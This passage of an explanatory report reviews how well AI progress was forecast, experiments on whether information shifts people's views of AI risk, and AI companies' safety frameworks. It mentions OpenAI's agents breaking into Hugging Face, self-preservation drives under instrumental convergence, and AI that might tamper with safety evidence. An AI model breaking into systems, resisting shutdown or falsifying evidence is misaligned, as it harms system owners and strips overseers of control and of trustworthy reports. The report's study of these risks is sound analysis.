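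Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Superforecasters tended to expect less change, which made them less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on other topics. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. So their underestimates of AI progress don't reflect a general habit of underestimating technology.

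Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Educated members of the public did much worse, with a typical score that would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. That fits the claim that most people are less aware of where AI is heading than informed people are, although most of the 38 questions weren't about AI.

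### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the year from 421 people, many of whom already expected rapid progress. It recruited them mostly by advertising on X and in its own newsletter. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for five years or less.

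Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress:

| Measure | Level when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
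| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

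Two of the starting scores jumped while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced its o3 model.

A few dozen people explained their forecasts. They underestimated scores on Cybench. Some had not looked at the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish results showing that their models were good at hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts were too high because they knew that companies train hard for that test and expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling near 90%. Epoch AI isn't sure why the scores fell short.

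The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because AI Digest gave forecasters a baseline that was too low. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. But forecasters also underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even with the correct baseline, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

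AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so the last forecast was not a big miss in itself. The reasoning behind it was worse, because many forecasters doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training in biology, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 reached that level.

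People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those scores therefore couldn't show which group was right about the longer run, since someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that this progress will lead to machines that can do every job.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second AI Digest survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. The survey covers topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and the outcomes will be known at the end of the year.

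### Expert forecasts that events overtook

LEAP, the monthly expert panel, started too recently for most of its forecasts to be checked, but AI has already exceeded several of them. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

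A reader of that report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved only one each, though together they had solved three. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was clearly too low, but the result doesn't show that AI had jumped five years ahead.

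The forecast for FrontierMath, a larger test, missed by a wider margin. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Benjamin Todd, one of the panelists, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He had expected 32% by the end of that year, and he was more optimistic than most.

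The median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which will probably turn out too low as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April. The Mythos preview raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. If the horizon doubled only every seven months after that, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December.

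The experts may have reasoned better than the result suggests. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. The experts seem to have extended that trend sensibly, but from a figure that was already out of date. AI Digest's forecasters had the same problem with revenue, and it is hard to avoid when developers wait months to release their best models.

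Todd blames two mistakes for his misses. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that test scores rise by a fixed amount in each period, when low scores tend to multiply. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%.

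### Mathematics

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and people had solved only one of them. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

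In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered Alpöge's announcement. The proof has been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In September, AI had already solved another Millennium Prize problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

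The experts gave the event a 60% chance and it happened, so it would be unfair to call their forecast wrong, but they expected it much later. If the risk of being overtaken is the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years comes to about 6% a year, and most of the experts presumably thought it less likely in the first year than in later ones. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

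AI researchers' forecasts in general had been further off. Todd cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem of this kind was about 2054.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Adoption was only slightly faster than most of the panel expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, compared with their forecast of about 4%. Someone who judged AI by its effect on the economy could reasonably conclude that the forecasts were about right.

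### Forecasts that came too soon

By contrast, the people who expect AGI soonest have overestimated progress. On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

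In February 2026, two of the scenario's writers graded the rest of it, which many readers had dismissed as fantasy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. Revenue grew faster than predicted. They had predicted $18 billion a year for OpenAI by the end of 2025, and it made about $20 billion. Todd reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the leading company.

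Other confident forecasts did worse. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but the best models then still failed about half the time on programming tasks that take a person a few hours. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Musk's. The one correct forecast was of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

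Some of the forecasts counted as failures in the ledger were wrong about timing. One is Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but within about a year AI was writing roughly that share at his company. Todd suggests that when a company leader promised something within six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18. Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete was off by more than that, since hospitals still employ them years after the deadline.

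Forecasters can also get the speed of progress right and its consequences wrong. In his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted enormous investment in AI, and actual investment was even higher. But he also expected openly available models to become less competitive as American companies guarded their methods. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* judges that prediction wrong because the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

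These records conflict partly because their questions were chosen in different ways. AI Forecast Ledger collects the predictions that got the most attention, and a prediction usually gets attention by being dramatic, which makes it less likely to come true. Benchmark questions have to use tests that AI hasn't mastered yet, and scores on those tests can hardly do anything but rise. A forecaster who is a little cautious about everything will therefore look good on the Ledger's predictions and bad on benchmark questions. Neither set is a fair sample of what people expected from AI, so a count of hits and misses is not very informative unless one also knows who chose the questions.

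### Forecasters who moved their dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later since *AI 2027*. Its writers later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later, and those medians moved later still during 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original estimates, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his to 2029, citing better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected, while Eli Lifland moved his to about 2032.

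Sceptics took this as a retreat. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, had called the AI 2027 scenario a work of fiction from the start. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that people had been building their world around a fantasy.

Then progress sped up, and forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project hardly changed its dates in August, but it moved them much earlier on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

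In that update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every contributor thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The contributors now also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company.

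Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, made a similar change in November, moving its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

These revisions show that some well-informed people now think they underrated the pace, but not that the new dates are right. The two groups probably relied on much of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately. Kokotajlo has moved his dates later and then earlier again in under two years. He was responding to new evidence, as a forecaster should, but anyone who had planned around just one of those dates would have had to change their plans.

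### From capabilities to catastrophe

Someone who misjudged AI's progress hasn't necessarily misjudged the danger. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so those results give little reason to trust the more worried participants over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, which gives some idea of how much the superforecasters' low expectations of AI affected their estimates. The superforecasters who took part had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. With the assumption, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. The two questions differed slightly, since the second didn't say that AI had to be the cause. Even with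 the assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was only half of what the experts had given without it. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what happens once very capable AI exists, which none of the resolved questions tested.

Most people's estimates of AI risk depend on the pace of progress. LEAP's experts thought a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was five times more likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow. By their own reasoning, an expert who expected slow progress and now sees rapid progress should be more worried.

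Biology is the best example of this, because experts estimated beforehand how much a specific advance in AI would change the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 seems to have done it by April 2025, before the study came out. Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help.

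Taken literally, these answers mean that the annual risk was already five times what the experts believed. Among the resolved forecasts, this is the strongest evidence that informed people underrated a danger as well as a capability. But an expert who learned that o3 had passed the test might decide that the test was easier than it had seemed, since advice about a failed experiment is only part of what someone needs to make a virus. The experts also thought that stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. If they were right, the danger depends at least as much on whether companies and governments adopt those measures as on how capable the models become.

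## Experiments on whether information changes people's view of the risk

If people underrate AI's dangers because they know too little, learning more should make them worry more. Surveys can show whether knowledge and worry go together, but to find out whether one causes the other, researchers have to give information to some people, withhold it from others and compare their answers. Several teams have done this, and the results depend heavily on what people learned.

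### What AI experts know about the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students in machine learning. They were about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed, most of whom were authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve research.

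Most of these experts barely knew the more specialised vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system whose only task is to keep a warehouse stocked can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it that goal.

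The survey's abstract mistakenly reports that 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the real figure is probably higher because the 63% includes people who recognised the name.

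About two thirds of the experts surveyed knew at least a little about the alignment problem, the best known of the survey's four safety terms. "Scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, was new or nearly new to 58%. But 43% knew as little about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, so the experts had gaps outside AI safety too.

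Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The first group wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

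Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlations support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, who know the terms because of their job, and many of them probably chose that job because they were worried. They could explain a good part of the gap in the belief that people could always turn AI off. About four of the roughly 26 people familiar with scalable oversight held that belief. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers and none of the eight held it, the share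 among the other 18 would be 22%, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to 19.

People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of the experts barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what the phrase means. The most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use that to argue that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, and this argument would be about as strong as Field's.

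Field also ran an experiment, a more direct test. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people who read Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario responded much like those who read the magazine article.

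Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In the written comments, one participant complained that the text extrapolated from a trend, and argued that applying the same reasoning to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. This participant understood the argument but rejected one of its premises, so a clearer explanation of instrumental convergence would probably not have helped.

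### A talk at Harvard

A longer and livelier presentation had more effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about why very advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

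*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. These 89 answered the same questions before and afterwards, including the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them did not change their answer at all. People who had known less about the arguments moved more:

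| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, much more than the mean did, mostly because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The median could therefore jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range.

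This looks like good evidence that information raises concern among people who lack it. However, before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave no clearly higher or lower estimates than people who knew little. That doesn't fit the idea that low concern comes from ignorance, although newcomers who attend a talk about human extinction are presumably more worried than other newcomers. After the talk, the people who had known least gave the highest estimates. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to show whether the experts had already heard the arguments or found Kestin's counterarguments more convincing than the rest of the audience did.

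The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares, who gave the talk, is one of the study's two authors.

### Headlines and forecasts

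Randomised experiments on the general public avoid most of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi ran three in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

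Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.25 would result if a quarter of the readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change. When Hoes and Gilardi used a scale from 1 to 10 in the third experiment, the increase was only 0.31, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

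The question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who gave a higher rating after reading the headlines may have decided that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking it any more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Their main aim was to test the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In the second, the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the result was of borderline statistical significance and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People rated present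 harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

So people can worry about both at once. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stories about extinction could affect which problems governments, regulators and funders work on. An experiment on individual readers can't detect that effect.

Telling people that powerful AI will arrive soon seems to have even less effect than headlines about extinction. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, on average, the forecasts made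 people modestly more concerned about unemployment but didn't change their views on policies such as retraining or limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found that date more believable.

The people who doubted the 2026 forecast were right to do so. As Benjamin Todd noted, AI had still had no large effect on employment by September 2026. An experiment like this measures whether people accept what they read, but someone who rejects a forecast may be judging it well.

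People can also worry about AI without knowing much about it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited factual knowledge of AI but widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs.

### First-hand use and real incidents

If people underrate AI because they haven't seen what it can do, using it should change their minds. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested this in July 2023 on 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

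Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Users were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, and 5 to 8 points more likely to see it as beneficial. They were no more worried about losing their own jobs.

In YouGov's 2023 poll, Americans who often used AI tools were much more likely to worry about AI ending humanity than those who never used them. If using AI reduces worry, as it did in Britain, something else probably makes frequent users worry more, such as following AI news more closely.

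Using a chatbot to tidy up an email mostly shows people that AI is useful. The participants never saw an AI agent work for hours unsupervised, which 2023 systems could not do, or break into a computer. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, cautions that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that came closest to testing a more alarming example. Engagious, a consultancy, was looking for messages that would build support for AI safety rules. In late July 2026, participants heard a message citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, in August, more details had emerged about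 how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Here a lack of information does seem to have kept concern down. But Engagious did not assign the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the message between rounds. In July it found that people supported the safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince them of the danger.

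In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why the break-in worked better than expert warnings: people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They add that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

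Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign groups and want to know what moves people to act. The ranking of messages suggests that people who accept the risk won't necessarily act on it. It doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail to change beliefs, because someone might believe such a warning and still choose the message about children.

### How long the effects last

None of these researchers report questioning participants again weeks or months later, so their results could overstate the lasting effect of information. Experiments on other subjects suggest that much of the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with an AI model, and 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper decline. When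 the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect of a conversation with AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect of a conversation with a skilled human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

If the Harvard audience's increase of 6.4 points faded at similar rates, less than 3 points would remain, and perhaps less than one. The effect of a public talk may fade at a different rate from that of a private conversation, and people who keep reading about AI get fresh reminders. Still, fading would fit the polls after spring 2023, when fear of extinction fell as the warnings dropped out of the news.

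### How much disagreement information could remove

Even if the shifts last, they are small compared with the disagreements. The Harvard audience's mean estimate started 34 points above that of AI Impacts' researchers. The largest rise in the study, 12 points among people who knew only a little about the arguments, equals about a third of that gap. People who already know the arguments change their views less. Months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed few minds, and sceptics and worried experts brought together by a 2023 project still disagreed widely afterwards.

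More information, especially about real events such as the Hugging Face break-in, could probably remove some of the public's disagreement with experts about what AI can do and whether serious accidents are likely. It would not necessarily make people more worried overall, since using ChatGPT reassured them. Experts disagree with each other over questions such as whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Information seems able to remove very little of that disagreement, because a sceptic can understand the argument that people couldn't and still think it wrong.

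## What AI companies plan to do about the risks

AI companies describe their plans for the most serious risks mainly in safety frameworks, the policies on dangerous capabilities that they began publishing in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

Using evidence up to 3 June, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published safety framework at the leading Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They thought these companies' ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to their own leadership on safety. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed risk threshold to a decision about releasing a model. They credited Meta with explaining more fully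 how it identifies threats and with including provisions on loss of control, but wanted it to make its thresholds measurable.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google follow roughly the same six steps. OpenAI's Astra model went through them in August and September 2026:

1. Choose a danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a danger only if AI could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and if someone can measure the capability involved.
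2. Set a threshold. OpenAI has two levels. "High" capabilities make existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, while "Critical" ones create a new kind without precedent. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
3. Test for it. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and its experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found and exploited new flaws.
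4. Apply the matching safeguards. Some are there to stop malicious users, others to stop the model from causing harm on its own. For Astra, OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring.
5. Decide on release. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.
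6. Report. OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), announced on 1 September that the model was Critical for cyberattacks and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The companies differ in the dangers they cover, where they put the thresholds and who decides:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
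| Highest thresholds for AI research | Progress doubles, or AI could replace all the company's researchers | Progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for several months, or AI becomes a superhuman researcher | AI could replace any team working on capabilities; a lower threshold covers "substantially" faster progress |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

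Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research, but OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has spent two years trying to define the point at which AI dangerously speeds up AI research. It worries that every other danger could then develop faster than anyone can prepare for it. The company set a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of progress.

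By February 2026 the lower threshold was hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Later that month the company rewrote the whole policy. It has since revised the definition of the research threshold twice, in April and July.

The current version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. The company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions:

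- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

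Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company each year uses three times as much computing power and gets three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Because yearly gains multiply, a company that doubled its rate would gain 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI only kept progress from slowing down. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, but AI keeps it at the old speed, then AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress has not accelerated. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

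Details like these mattered because the measurements were so close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through Anthropic's reports and the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

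On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it said that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

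Acting on expectations is sensible here because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of its public assessment, and Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

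Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its own plan for this stage has five parts:

- research into unusually strong security, to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers
- complete records of critical AI development work, which AI searches for security threats and for worrying behavior by staff or by AI systems
- systematic checks of Claude's alignment
- internal testers who find more weaknesses in its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays for reporting them
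- published risk reports, with a review by at least one independent party

Anthropic also lists what it thinks the whole industry should do at the same threshold, and that list is much more demanding than its own plan. A developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its model wouldn't make anyone, including a team backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and should allow for the possibility that the AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

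By its own account, Anthropic has not promised to do everything that safety requires at the threshold it has now met. This is better evidence that nobody has a reliable plan than a critic's opinion would be, because Anthropic has commercial reasons to sound more confident.

It is also unclear how much of the policy now applies. Some of its strictest requirements, including a mandatory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, those requirements may not apply yet. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications and will report more later.

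### If the safeguards are not ready

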